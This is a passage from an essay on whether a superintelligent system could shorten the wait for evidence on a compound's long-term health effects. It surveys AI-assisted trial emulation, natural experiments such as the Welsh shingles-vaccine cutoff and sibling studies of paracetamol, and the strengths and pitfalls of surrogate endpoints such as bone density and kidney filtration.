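Emulations take a lot of skilled work, and AI systems have begun to do some of it. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, that uses a written protocol to select groups of patients from the hospital's records. This is difficult because the basic part of the records alone has more than 150 tables, and a program that confuses a prescription with a dose actually given will run without errors but select the wrong patients.

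In tests on complex artificial databases, the system got every required output right in 95.1% of 144 runs, compared with 60.4% when the same AI looked up the same instructions by ordinary search. Five analysts who had used the system gave median estimates of 40 hours for a typical study without it and 28 hours with it.

The system mainly saves labour. It can also prevent bias from coding mistakes, but it doesn't correct for confounders missing from the records. Li and colleagues tested whether the system carried out protocols correctly and did not compare its results with those of trials.

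*TrialCalibre* (Habibdoust and Song, 2025) proposes a team of AI agents that would try to correct for bias. The agents would first emulate a finished trial and measure how far their result was from the trial's. They would then emulate a trial that nobody has run, for a new use of the same drug, and adjust the result for the earlier error. For example, the emulation of SURPASS-CVOT gave 0.83 and the trial gave 0.92, so the emulation was about 10% too low. If a second emulation gave 0.80, the corrected figure would be about 0.89.

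This works only if the error is similar both times. That assumption can be risky. In the semaglutide study, the same data and methods gave a good answer for heart attacks and a bad one for deaths. TrialCalibre is so far only a design, and Habibdoust and Song report no tests of it. They say that how to judge when an error carries over is an open research problem.

In *Information Set Emulation* (2026), Fujita and Hattori propose dealing with confounding more directly, by having an AI extract facts that doctors' notes often contain but insurance claims lack, such as how frail a patient seems or why the doctor chose a treatment. The AI would label each fact with the time it refers to, when it was recorded, and whether the doctor could have known it when choosing the treatment. The main adjustment would leave out facts that might be results of the treatment, such as frailty noted in a discharge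 summary, which the treatment may have caused.

This could reduce bias as well as work. If doctors had noted which patients they expected to die soon, an AI that read the notes might have corrected the false result about semaglutide and deaths. But Fujita and Hattori have tested the idea only on artificial data, and they acknowledge that neither an AI nor a human can recover evidence that is missing from both the records and the protocol.

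A superintelligent system could presumably do all of this far better and at very little cost. It could emulate thousands of finished trials instead of 106, and learn in detail which kinds of question the method answers wrongly. That would make its answers about a new drug's effects in the first few years of use much more trustworthy. It would have far less to learn from about effects that begin after ten years, because so few randomised trials have lasted that long.

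## Answers that may already lie in records and stored samples

When people have used a compound for decades, those it harms after fifteen years have already fallen ill, and their doctors have probably recorded it. Researchers still lack a fair comparison between users and non-users, because most users chose to use the compound. Occasionally, though, a rule, an accident or inheritance determines who is exposed almost at random. This is called a natural experiment, and a good one can settle a question about long-term effects as soon as somebody notices it.

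### A birthday in September 1933

Wales began offering a shingles vaccine to older people on 1 September 2013. People born on or after 2 September 1933 were eligible for at least a year, while people born earlier never were. Eyting, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia*, used this rule to test whether the vaccine affects dementia, which none of its trials had measured. People born a week apart have no reason to differ in diet, income or genes. But only 0.01% of those born just before the cutoff ever had the vaccine, compared with 47.2% of those born just after it.

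The researchers had health records for 282,541 adults, 35,307 of whom were diagnosed with dementia over seven years. Dementia becomes more common with age, so they modelled how the risk changed with week of birth on each side of the cutoff, then measured the jump at the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. Being eligible for the vaccine lowered the risk by 1.3 percentage points.

More than half of the eligible people never had the vaccine, so the effect of having it must be larger:

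effect of the vaccine = change in dementia at the cutoff / change in vaccination at the cutoff

These figures give an estimate of 1.3/0.472, or about 2.8 percentage points. The published estimate is higher, at 3.5 points (about a fifth of the risk), presumably because it used a narrower range of birth dates. Its 95% interval is wide, from 0.6 to 7.1 points.

The comparison is valid only if the cutoff affected dementia solely through the vaccine. Eyting and colleagues found that people on either side of it had similar education and earlier illnesses, and were equally likely to take statins or have a flu vaccine. A cutoff of 2 September in other years made no difference to dementia. The same method also showed that the vaccine cut shingles by 37%, close to the results of earlier trials.

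Chance is harder to rule out with one study. If the vaccine did nothing, a result this strong would still turn up about one time in fifty. But the team also found fewer dementia deaths among eligible people in death certificates from England and Wales, and *The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages* mentions a similar result from Australia. *Herpes zoster vaccination and incident dementia in Canada*, by Pomirchy, Chung and colleagues, examines another age cutoff, in Ontario. Eligibility there lowered the risk of dementia by about 2 percentage points over five years, according to Epocrates' *More evidence supports dementia‑delaying effect of zoster vaccination*.

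A 2026 review, *Association Between Herpes Zoster Vaccination and Dementia Risk*, says that prospective or randomised studies are still needed to establish whether the vaccine itself reduces dementia risk, partly because of confounding. This caution is fair for the ordinary observational studies it covers, but rather strict for the cutoff studies, which have much less confounding. Their limits are narrower: the Welsh study mainly concerns people aged 79 to 80 and an older type of vaccine, with at most eight years of follow-up.

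The seven years ended in 2020, and the team's first public version, *Causal evidence that herpes zoster vaccination prevents a proportion of dementia cases*, appeared in May 2023. A superintelligent system that had thought of the comparison could have saved most of the roughly three years in between. It might have seen the first signs earlier, since the two groups began to diverge after just over a year. But it could not have had seven-year results before 2020.

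### Blood that the US military kept

Written records help only with exposures that somebody wrote down, but researchers can use stored samples to measure an exposure decades after it happened, even if nobody suspected it at the time.

The US military tests its personnel for HIV every two years and keeps the leftover serum, the liquid part of the blood. In 2022 Bjornevik and colleagues used this archive to study whether the Epstein-Barr virus, which causes glandular fever, leads to multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord.

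The difficulty was that almost everyone catches this virus. *The enigmatic links between Epstein-Barr virus infection and multiple sclerosis* reports that 95% of the first samples already contained antibodies to it. The archive covered more than 10 million people, of whom 955 developed MS and 801 of those had usable samples. Only 35 of the 801 were uninfected at the start. Of these, 34 caught the virus before their MS began, compared with 61 of 107 similar people who stayed free of MS. Infection raised the risk about 32-fold, and the disease followed after a median of 7.5 years, according to *A role for the Epstein–Barr virus in multiple sclerosis aetiology?*

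The samples show that infection came first, so early MS is unlikely to explain the infections. Who caught the virus wasn't random, which makes this a weaker natural experiment than the Welsh one, but the effect is very large. A confounder would have to be associated with both the infection and MS by a factor of about 63 to explain it away, according to the E-value formula. The researchers also found no added risk of MS with cytomegalovirus, which spreads in a similar way, so a general tendency to catch infections can't be the explanation.

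*Falling down the biological rabbit hole* points out that the large effect depends on those 35 patients and 107 controls. Comparing everyone by whether they were infected on joining the military gives an odds ratio of only 1.6, but that comparison is poor because most of the people who were uninfected on joining caught the virus later. The small numbers are a better objection. If four of the 35 had stayed uninfected instead of one, the odds ratio among the initially uninfected would have been about 6 instead of 25.6. The effect would still be large, but its size is much less certain.

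The same approach could work for a compound if it leaves a lasting trace. Antibodies to Epstein-Barr virus persist for life, and some industrial pollutants stay in the blood for years. A sweetener that the body clears within a day or two would be much harder to study this way, because one old sample would show only whether the person had consumed it shortly before giving the sample.

### Genes as a coin toss

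Most people have two copies of each gene and pass one at random to each child. If one version of a gene raises the level of some substance in the blood, its carriers resemble the treated group in a randomised trial of that substance. Their exposure starts at conception, so a carrier aged sixty has already had sixty years of it. Researchers can compare carriers with non-carriers to learn what the substance does, a method called **Mendelian randomisation**.

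It requires three assumptions. The gene version must actually change the level of the substance. It must not be more common among people who have a higher or lower risk for some other reason, such as their ancestry. And it must affect the disease only through the substance. If all three hold, the calculation is the same as for the vaccine:

effect of the substance = gene's effect on the disease / gene's effect on the substance

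The best-known use of the method concerned HDL, often called "good" cholesterol. People whose HDL is one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between people) have 38% lower odds of a heart attack, so drug companies hoped that raising HDL would prevent heart attacks.

Voight and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, tested whether HDL protects against heart attacks by studying a variant of the LIPG gene. About 2.6% of people carry it, and *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoprotein* reports that it raises HDL by roughly 0.29 standard deviations. If HDL were as protective as the observational odds ratio of 0.62 per standard deviation suggested, carriers should have had an odds ratio of 0.62 to the power of 0.29, or 0.87. The researchers compared 20,913 people who had had heart attacks with 95,407 who had not, and found an odds ratio of 0.99.

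Odds ratios multiply, so the division uses their logarithms: ln(0.99)/0.29 is −0.035, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.97 per standard deviation of HDL. That is almost no protection. A score combining 14 gene variants gave 0.93. For LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, a similar score gave 2.13, so the method could find an effect when there was one. These figures come from *CANHEART*, which adds that drugs that raised HDL also failed in large trials. (Torcetrapib was one of them.)

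Later evidence has complicated this result, which is often described as a clean success. The interval around 0.99 ran from 0.88 to 1.11, or 0.64 to 1.43 per standard deviation of HDL, so the study only just excluded the hoped-for 0.62. With 122,733 cases of heart disease, *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* found an odds ratio of 0.90 for the same gene version. The same conversion gives about 0.70 per standard deviation, which taken alone would mean that HDL protects the heart after all.

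*Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* reports that larger studies also found that this gene version raises triglycerides, another kind of blood fat. That breaks the third assumption, so the result can't be taken alone. Variants in other genes give conflicting results. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* describes one HDL-raising variant associated with more heart disease and two associated with less. In *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions*, Burgess, Freitag and colleagues (2014) used 185 variants to separate the effects of HDL, LDL and triglycerides, and concluded that HDL may be protective.

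The genetic evidence of 2012 was a good reason to doubt HDL-raising drugs, but it could not firmly establish the size of HDL's own effect. More cases made the estimates more precise but did not show which genes gave reliable ones. A superintelligent system might do much better if it understood in detail what each gene does in the body.

### Siblings and paracetamol

In September 2025 President Trump advised pregnant women against taking paracetamol, known in America as acetaminophen or Tylenol, because of a supposed risk of autism. In 2022 *A Systematic Review of the Link Between Autism Spectrum Disorder and Acetaminophen* had already looked at 13 studies and found that all of them pointed to a link with developmental disorders. But women take paracetamol for pain, fever and infections, and a woman's health and genes may also affect her child.

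Comparing siblings removes much of this problem. If a woman took paracetamol in one pregnancy but not in another, her two children have the same mother and usually the same father and home. The Swedish study *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children’s Risk of Autism* (2024) covered nearly 2.5 million children. Those whose mothers had used paracetamol developed autism at 1.05 times the rate of other children. When they were compared with their own siblings, the ratio was 0.98. Autism was not more common with heavier use, as the ratios for low, medium and high use were 0.85, 0.96 and 0.88.

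The obvious weakness was the record of who took the drug. Only about 7.5% of the Swedish mothers were recorded as users, whereas Thompson, Waldie and colleagues (2014) found in *Associations between Acetaminophen Use during Pregnancy and ADHD Symptoms* that 49.8% of mothers in a New Zealand study had taken it. People buy paracetamol in shops and forget taking it. If many of the "unexposed" children were exposed, a real harm would look smaller than it is.

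A Danish study of 1.5 million children shows how much unrecorded paracetamol use can matter. According to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026), prescriptions identified just 2.1% of the children as exposed. The ratio for autism was 1.03 in the whole population and 1.09 between siblings, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers thought an increase of more than 12% unlikely. But if half of the mothers took paracetamol, as in New Zealand, about 49% of the supposedly unexposed children were exposed, and a true ratio of 1.2 would show up as 1.2/(1 + 0.49 × 0.2), or 1.09. By the same arithmetic, an upper limit of 1.12 would allow a true ratio of about 1.27. This is probably too pessimistic, since women with prescriptions may take more than women who buy paracetamol occasionally, but the Danish result alone is still weak reassurance.

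Hong Kong has better records for this purpose. MIMS's *Prenatal paracetamol exposure cleared of ASD, ADHD risk in offspring* reports that 43.3% of 708,020 mother-child pairs there had a recorded exposure. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Prenatal Acetaminophen (Paracetamol) Use*, compared siblings in these families and found a ratio of 1.00 for autism, with an interval of 0.91 to 1.11. As a negative control, they also examined paracetamol taken before the pregnancy, which can hardly harm a child not yet conceived. It too seemed to raise the risk in an ordinary comparison, so something about the mothers must have been responsible. The records still omit paracetamol bought without a prescription.

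Some evidence does link paracetamol use in pregnancy to ADHD. The review *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* describes a study that measured paracetamol in umbilical cord blood, so it did not rely on mothers remembering what they took. Higher levels were associated with 2.25 to 2.86 times the odds of ADHD. But the body clears paracetamol within about a day, so cord blood shows only what the mother took around the birth. The review also notes that mothers with a greater genetic tendency to ADHD were more likely to take paracetamol, and children inherit those genes.

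A large effect on autism now looks very unlikely, but an increase of 5% or 10% would be hard to rule out with any of these studies. *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review that reached much the same conclusion. The associations shrank in the best studies, but small ones remained in some analyses.

Viktor Ahlqvist, who led the Swedish study, and Brian Lee blame the late answer partly on the exclusion of pregnant women from trials. In a commentary quoted in CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn’t increase risk of child’s autism or ADHD*, they write that evidence on a drug's safety in pregnancy usually arrives only after wide use. But the Hong Kong records go back to 2001 and the Danish births to 1997, so someone who had thought of comparing siblings could have had a fairly good answer years before the press conference.

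### Searching everything at once

A superintelligent system could look for such comparisons by reading every country's rules on drugs and food, finding every shortage, price change and factory closure that changed who consumed what, and checking each one against every disease in the health records. It could also check every gene and every collection of stored blood samples against those diseases.

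In a very small search of this kind, described in *Retrospective In Silico Analysis of Routine Laboratory Data*, Rodomonti, Pache and colleagues (2025) used software to extract old test results for seven viruses in 10,669 patients with MS and 42,222 patients with other diseases. The results supported a specific link between MS and Epstein-Barr virus. But because these people were already patients, their tests are much weaker evidence than the military samples of whether the infection or MS came first.

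Large searches produce false alarms. The Welsh dementia result had a p-value of 0.019, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong 1.9% of the time. If a system made 10,000 comparisons where there was no real effect, it would find about 190 such results. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold, which requires more cases. To allow for a million comparisons, the 1.96 in the formula for the number of cases becomes about 5.45. A study of the sweetener would then need about 4,750 cases of kidney disease instead of 943, still a modest number for national health records. The system could also search one country's records and confirm its findings in another's, as researchers did with the shingles vaccine.

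Weak natural experiments are a bigger problem. The Welsh cutoff changed vaccination by 47 percentage points, but few rules change what people eat by that much. Suppose a sugar tax raised use of the sweetener from 40% to 50% in one region, while use stayed at 40% in the next. The 20-year risks of kidney disease would be 5.5% and 5.4%, and researchers would need about 810,000 people in each region to detect the difference. The system might find that many. But if the first region's risk were also 0.05 points higher for an unrelated reason, the estimate of the sweetener's effect would be off by half a point, because the difference in risk is divided by the 10-point change in use. That error is half the sweetener's true effect. A sugar tax would also be a bad choice even with perfect records, because it would change how much sugar people ate.

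### The sweetener after thirty years, and on its first day

If the sweetener has been on sale for thirty years, everyone who took it up in the first ten has at least twenty years of use or former use behind them. The system would have several places to look:

| Source | What it could look for | What could spoil the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | a country that approved the sweetener ten years before its neighbour | other changes in diet or medical care at the same time |
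| Stored samples | traces of it in blood or urine that people gave repeatedly over many years | too few samples per person to show long-term use |
| Inheritance | a gene version that slows the body's removal of the sweetener | the same gene also slowing the removal of other harmful substances |
| Siblings | pairs in which only one used it | the one who used it doing so because of diabetes |

Inherited differences might be the most promising source of answers. The system could look for a gene variant that slows the body's removal of the sweetener. A variant that gives people a sweet tooth would be useless, because it would also affect how much sugar they eat. Suppose half of all users had the slow-removal variant and therefore had 50% more sweetener in their blood. If the harm it caused rose in proportion, their 20-year risk might be 6.5% instead of 6%, and detecting that difference would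 take about 37,000 users with the variant and 37,000 without it. The system could then repeat the comparison among people who never used the sweetener. If the variant made no difference to their kidneys, the sweetener would be the likely cause of the extra risk among users.

With access to the records, a superintelligent system might do all this in days. It would not always need to know what each person ate, because comparing two countries takes only sales figures and the dates when people lived there. But if nobody had kept sales figures or samples, or if everyone had been equally exposed from the same date, it would have no groups to compare. The study of Epstein-Barr virus nearly had this problem, because only 35 patients out of more than 10 million people were useful for the comparison.

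On the day the sweetener goes on sale, the system would find nothing about its long-term effects in any of these sources. No old blood sample contains it, no past rule affected who ate it, and a gene that slows its removal from the body does no harm to people who have never consumed it.

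## Early markers in place of late outcomes

Once people start using the sweetener, researchers can look for changes in their bodies before anyone falls ill. An early measurement that stands in for a late outcome is called a surrogate endpoint. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, and tumour size as a surrogate for survival. More than half of all drug approvals in America and Europe now rest on surrogate endpoints, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025).

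A surrogate marker that reliably predicts a late outcome shortens the wait for results, which neither faster work nor more volunteers can do. But if the marker is unreliable, a deadly drug can appear successful.

### What a marker has to do

Some markers correlate with a disease but don't predict it. People with kidney disease are often anaemic, for example, but mostly because their kidneys are already failing.

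Other markers predict a disease without helping to cause it. Yellow fingers in a healthy person predict lung cancer because they usually come from smoking. Scrubbing the fingers clean would improve the marker without changing the risk of cancer.

To judge a treatment, researchers ideally want a marker through which the treatment's whole effect passes. The statistician Ross Prentice put this into a criterion in 1989. Once you know a person's marker, knowing whether they had the treatment should tell you nothing more about their risk:

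P(disease | marker, treatment) = P(disease | marker)

Suppose 20% of people with some early sign of kidney damage develop kidney disease within 20 years, compared with 4% of people without it. If 6.25% of non-users and 12.5% of sweetener users have the sign, their overall risks are 5% and 6%, as in the invented example. If Prentice's criterion holds, a trial only has to count the people who have the sign, and it needs about 340 people per group instead of 8,150.

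But suppose the sweetener also harms the kidneys in a way that leaves no early sign, so that users without the sign have a risk of 6% rather than 4%. The true risk across all users is then almost 8%, but the trial would still predict 6%.

Prentice's criterion is hard to apply because it requires that the treatment have no remaining effect on the disease once the marker is accounted for, and no trial can show that an effect is exactly zero. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criterion conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Researchers usually compare many finished trials instead, to see whether the treatments that improved the marker most also prevented the most disease. Taylor and colleagues rank this kind of evidence above evidence that the marker predicts disease in individuals, and well above a plausible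 biological explanation.

### Better markers, more deaths

People whose hearts produce many extra beats after a heart attack are at higher risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (CAST, 1991) tested this in 1,498 patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress.

NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The drugs had more than doubled the risk of death in patients chosen because the marker responded. More markers might not have helped, because fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were no more common with the drugs than with the placebo. The researchers could not say why the patients had died.

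Torcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, though genetic studies later cast doubt on HDL's protective role. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, gave 15,067 people either torcetrapib and a statin or a statin alone. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 25%. Both changes suggested fewer heart attacks, but the rate of heart attacks, strokes and other major events was 25% higher than with the statin alone, and the death rate was 58% higher. The researchers had planned for four and a half years but stopped the trial after a median of 550 days, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010).

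This time there were warning signs. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points, increased the salt-retaining hormone aldosterone and lowered potassium. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of drug development, attributes the deaths to these side effects. The evidence for this is mixed. Patients whose blood pressure rose by more than 2.5 points died less often than the others (0.9% against 1.5%), and Barter and colleagues could not rule out that the drug's intended action was itself harmful. A superintelligent system would surely have flagged the blood pressure readings, but it would have found it much harder to work out whether they outweighed a large improvement in cholesterol.

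Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. It can happen even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the marker. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change to a subscription service that greatly increases use among loyal customers and slightly reduces it among those likely to leave. The change raises both average use and the number of cancellations.

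Early markers still mislead regulators. The FDA can grant a drug accelerated approval based on a surrogate such as tumour shrinkage, on condition that later trials confirm a real benefit. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) reports that a growing number of these trials have failed to confirm one, and that the FDA has withdrawn such approvals for 31 cancer drugs, 25 of them since 2020.

### Bone density and fractures

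Bone density has passed a demanding test as a surrogate for fractures. In 2013 academics began the SABRE project to find out whether a drug's effect on bone density predicts its effect on fractures. They pooled 52 randomised trials with more than 160,000 patients, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*.

Each trial is one point on a graph of the drug's effect on density against its effect on fractures. R² is the share of the variation in fracture effects that the density effects account for. For spine fractures, and for all other fractures combined, at least one measure of density had an R² above 0.65, a common benchmark for a strong surrogate. R² was lower for hip fractures alone, partly because hip fractures are rare.

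The FDA (2025) accepted the surrogate on 19 December 2025, twelve years after the project began. Doctors had used density scans since the 1980s, and the project needed no new patients. According to the Institute for Progress's *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, the researchers spent about five years finding the old trials and negotiating with the companies that owned the data, and another seven dealing with the FDA. They had around $2 million for the whole project.

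A superintelligent system could have done the analysis in an afternoon, but only once it had the data. Teslo expects AI to help find and test surrogates, and thinks institutions will remain the main obstacle, which is hard to dispute in the case of bone density.

A trial may now need 500 to 1,000 patients rather than more than 10,000. The Institute for Progress estimated that trials would last less than 18 months, but they will still need at least 24, because the FDA accepted the change in hip density over 24 months as the measure.

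### The surrogate index

One marker rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They first take older data on people whose early markers and late outcomes are both known, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the markers. They then run a new randomised trial just long enough to measure the markers, calculate each participant's predicted outcome, and compare the average prediction in the two groups. In the simplest version:

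estimated long-term effect = sum over markers of (treatment's effect on the marker × marker's weight in the prediction)

Besides random assignment, the method needs two assumptions. **Surrogacy** is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of markers, meaning that the entire effect on the outcome passes through them. **Comparability** means that the same marker values predict the same outcome in the older data and in the trial.

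Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job programme for people on welfare. In Riverside, a randomised trial tracked the employment of 5,445 people for nine years. The programme raised their average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside results and tried to estimate this effect from the first few quarters, using data on 13,725 people from three other places as the older data.

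| Quarters of data used | Estimate if the early effect simply continued | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate very close to the nine-year result. The benefit faded over time, so assuming that the early effect would last gave nearly twice the true figure.

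This is impressive, but the test was easier than it looks because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters. An effect of 11.7 points in those quarters contributes about 2 points (11.7 × 6/36) to the average, so the early data already contained almost a third of the answer. For the sweetener, none of the extra disease occurs in the early years.

The estimate also depends heavily on the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. Comparability failed a statistical test in these data. The estimate may still have been accurate because a difference that affects treated and untreated people equally cancels out. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data show only that the effect lies between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Without comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Athey and colleagues could test the assumptions only because they had the nine-year results, which someone with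 just a short trial and older data would lack.

The older data can also reintroduce confounding. If diabetes both changes a marker and damages the kidneys in other ways, the model will give that marker too much weight. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases where such a cause is hidden.

The method is already useful where mistakes are easy to reverse, as with changes to a website. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) tested it on 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that the gain from running more and shorter tests probably outweighed the loss of reliability. A mistake about a compound's health effects could cause permanent harm, such as kidney damage.

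### Seeing the sweetener's harm before year ten

The obvious marker for the kidneys is their filtration rate, which is the volume of blood they clean each minute, adjusted for body size. Doctors estimate it from a blood test. A rate that stays below 60 ml a minute for three months counts as chronic kidney disease.

Suppose the volunteers in a sweetener trial start with a kidney filtration rate of 90 ml a minute and normally lose 1 ml a minute each year. The sweetener has no effect on 99 users in 100 but raises the other's loss to between 1.5 and 3 ml a minute each year. The harm goes unnoticed for the first decade because that person's rate takes 10 to 20 years to fall below the threshold of 60.

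After five years, the affected users have lost at least 7.5. If 10% of non-users have lost that much for other reasons, including test errors, about 11% of users will have lost that much too. Detecting this difference takes about 14,700 people per group. If more accurate tests reduced the share of non-users from 10% to 3%, about 5,300 per group would be enough. So a large trial could detect the harm in year five, long before the first extra case of the disease.

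The choice of analysis matters because the average user in this example loses only about 0.0125 ml/min more each year than the average non-user, a difference too small for any realistic trial to detect.

Averages work much better for kidney drugs, which presumably help a large share of the patients who take them. Taylor and colleagues describe an analysis of 66 randomised trials, which covered 186,312 people and 17 kinds of treatment, according to Odler and Fu (2024), in *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression*. The treatments' effects on average filtration loss over three years accounted for 97% of the variation in their effects on serious outcomes such as dialysis. The relationship was roughly:

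hazard ratio = e^(−0.35 × reduction in yearly loss)

A drug that reduces the yearly loss of kidney function by 0.75 lowers the risk by about 23%. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency accept this yearly loss as a surrogate for kidney drugs.

Applying the formula to the sweetener would be a serious mistake. At a hazard ratio of 1.2, it would imply an extra average loss of 0.52 a year, some 40 times the figure in the example. A trial of a few hundred people per group could rule out a loss that large, and the sweetener would seem safe. The formula comes from treatments for people whose kidneys were mostly already at risk, so even with an R² of 97% it is a poor guide to a harm that affects one healthy person in a hundred.

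### A drug that lowers filtration and protects the kidneys

Even the direction of an early change can mislead. SGLT2 inhibitors are diabetes drugs that also slow kidney disease. *Effects of Empagliflozin on Progression of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2023) reports on a trial of one of them, empagliflozin, in 6,609 patients. In the first two months, the drug lowered kidney filtration by 2.12 ml a minute compared with a placebo. After that, filtration fell each year by 1.37 ml a minute in patients on the drug and by 2.75 ml a minute in patients on the placebo.

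By these figures, the drug group would still have been about 1 ml a minute worse off after a year, and would have caught up only after about 21 months. Anyone who judged the drug by filtration in the first year would have concluded that it harmed the kidneys. *Renal Protection with SGLT2 Inhibitors* says the early dip at first obscured the benefit.

The dip probably occurs because the drug lowers the pressure inside the kidney's tiny filters, so they clean less blood but suffer less damage. When patients stopped taking the drug, the dip reversed within four weeks. A harmful sweetener could raise the pressure, making the kidneys look better for a few years while damaging them.

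Researchers can allow for the early dip in filtration by ignoring the first two months, or by measuring filtration again after people stop taking the drugs. But they learned to interpret the dip from long trials of these drugs. A new compound might have a temporary effect that lasts two years instead of two months.

Other markers captured only part of empagliflozin's benefit. Protein in the urine, blood pressure and blood sugar together accounted for 41% of its effect on the trial's main outcome, with an interval of 23% to 77%. A surrogate index built from those markers would probably have shown a benefit, but the estimate might have been less than half the real size.

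### Ageing clocks and markers built by AI

Some researchers hope for a single marker that would cover many late effects. One candidate is the epigenetic clock, which estimates a person's biological age from chemical tags on their DNA. Researchers trained the first clocks to predict age in years, and some newer ones to predict death or the pace of ageing. If such a clock were a valid surrogate for lifespan, a one-year trial might show whether a compound shortens lives.

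Epigenetic clocks respond to treatment. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* compares 16 clocks across 51 studies and finds the strongest responses in those trained to predict death or the pace of ageing. *Semaglutide slows epigenetic aging in a randomized trial of HIV-associated lipohypertrophy* reports an effect within 32 weeks, although the researchers chose that analysis only after the trial.

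The meaning of a response is much less clear. In *A Multidomain Lifestyle Intervention Is Associated With Improved Functional Trajectories*, a small trial in frail older people, the eight people in the control group were 4.1 years older on one clock after six months, and the 16 on the programme were 0.9 years younger. Two older clocks showed no difference. People don't age four years in six months, so much of that result must be noise or a temporary change in the blood. In *Epigenetic and microbiome responses to greens supplementation in obese older adults*, a trial of a vegetable supplement, one clock unexpectedly moved towards older age, possibly because the mix of blood cells had shifted.

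Johnson and Sinclair (2026), in *Turning back time*, list 41 human studies of treatments and newer clocks, and still call the clocks investigational. This caution comes from inside the industry, since Johnson works for a longevity company. Clocks need the kind of evidence that SABRE assembled for bone density, which for clocks would mean many trials in which treatments changed both the clock reading and the number of deaths. Even with that evidence, a general clock might easily miss slow damage to one organ in 1% of people.

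AI can already help test markers. In Li and Wei's SurroPilot, a language model reads a description of a trial, picks possible markers and writes the code, while established statistical methods do the causal analysis. SurroPilot looks for groups of patients in whom a marker works better or worse than average. On data from an HIV trial, it recovered the variables that experts had chosen and produced results similar to theirs. The tool saves skilled labour, but it needs data from a trial that has already recorded the outcome.

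A superintelligent system could search thousands of proteins, scans and DNA tags for better markers. But each finished trial provides only one point on the graph, however many patients it had. If a system tested 10,000 worthless markers against ten trials, the best would almost certainly reach an R² above 0.8 by luck, well over the benchmark that bone density had to meet. A good understanding of biology would rule out many false candidates, and more trials with late outcomes would rule out the rest.

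### Why a new kind of effect still needs late outcomes

Finished trials show that a marker works for the kinds of treatment they tested, but it may not work for others. Fluoride increased the bone density of people with osteoporosis but did not reduce their fractures, and *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* says that fractures increased. Fluoride had changed the bone mineral, making the bone denser but more brittle. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues note that lowering LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for statins but seems less reliable for fibrates, another class of drugs.

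The Institute for Progress argues that fluoride was a special case, and that today's rules would stop such a drug before it reached patients, because developers must first show in animals that denser bones are also stronger. This is a reasonable defence, and it suggests how a superintelligent system could do better than statistics alone. If the system could establish that a new compound acts the same way as older ones, and has no other important effects, it could use their marker with some confidence. With torcetrapib, researchers couldn't be sure that there were no other important effects, even after the deaths.

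Kidney disease is well suited to early markers, because nobody reaches kidney failure without losing filtration first. If a trial found that a growing number of sweetener users were losing filtration unusually fast, that would be strong evidence of harm, and a regulator might sensibly act on it in year five. Finding no such loss would be much less informative, since the damage might begin in year nine or first affect something the blood test doesn't measure.

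On the first day, the system could propose a more sensitive marker for that kind of damage. To validate it, researchers would need data on people whose marker had changed and who were then followed long enough to see whether they fell ill. If no earlier compound had harmed the kidneys in the same way, the first such data would come from the sweetener's own users, none of whom would develop the disease before year ten.

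## Whether simulation could stand in for people

Each of the shortcuts considered so far requires people to take the compound and researchers to measure something in them. A good enough simulation would require neither. The superintelligent system would model the sweetener and the human body on a computer, simulate twenty years in an afternoon and count the cases of kidney disease.

People use the word "simulation" for at least four kinds of program, which have very different prospects of doing this:

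| Kind of program | What it is built from | Can it predict the effect of something nobody has tried? |
|---|---|---|
| Equations for a known mechanism | measurements of how parts of the body work | yes, if the new treatment acts only through parts that the equations cover |
| "Virtual cells" | laboratory experiments that alter genes in cells | partly, for the cells' early response |
| Models of patients' histories | medical records | no, they learn what usually follows what |
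| Trial forecasters | results of earlier trials, scientific papers, sometimes patient records | sometimes, if the treatment resembles older ones |

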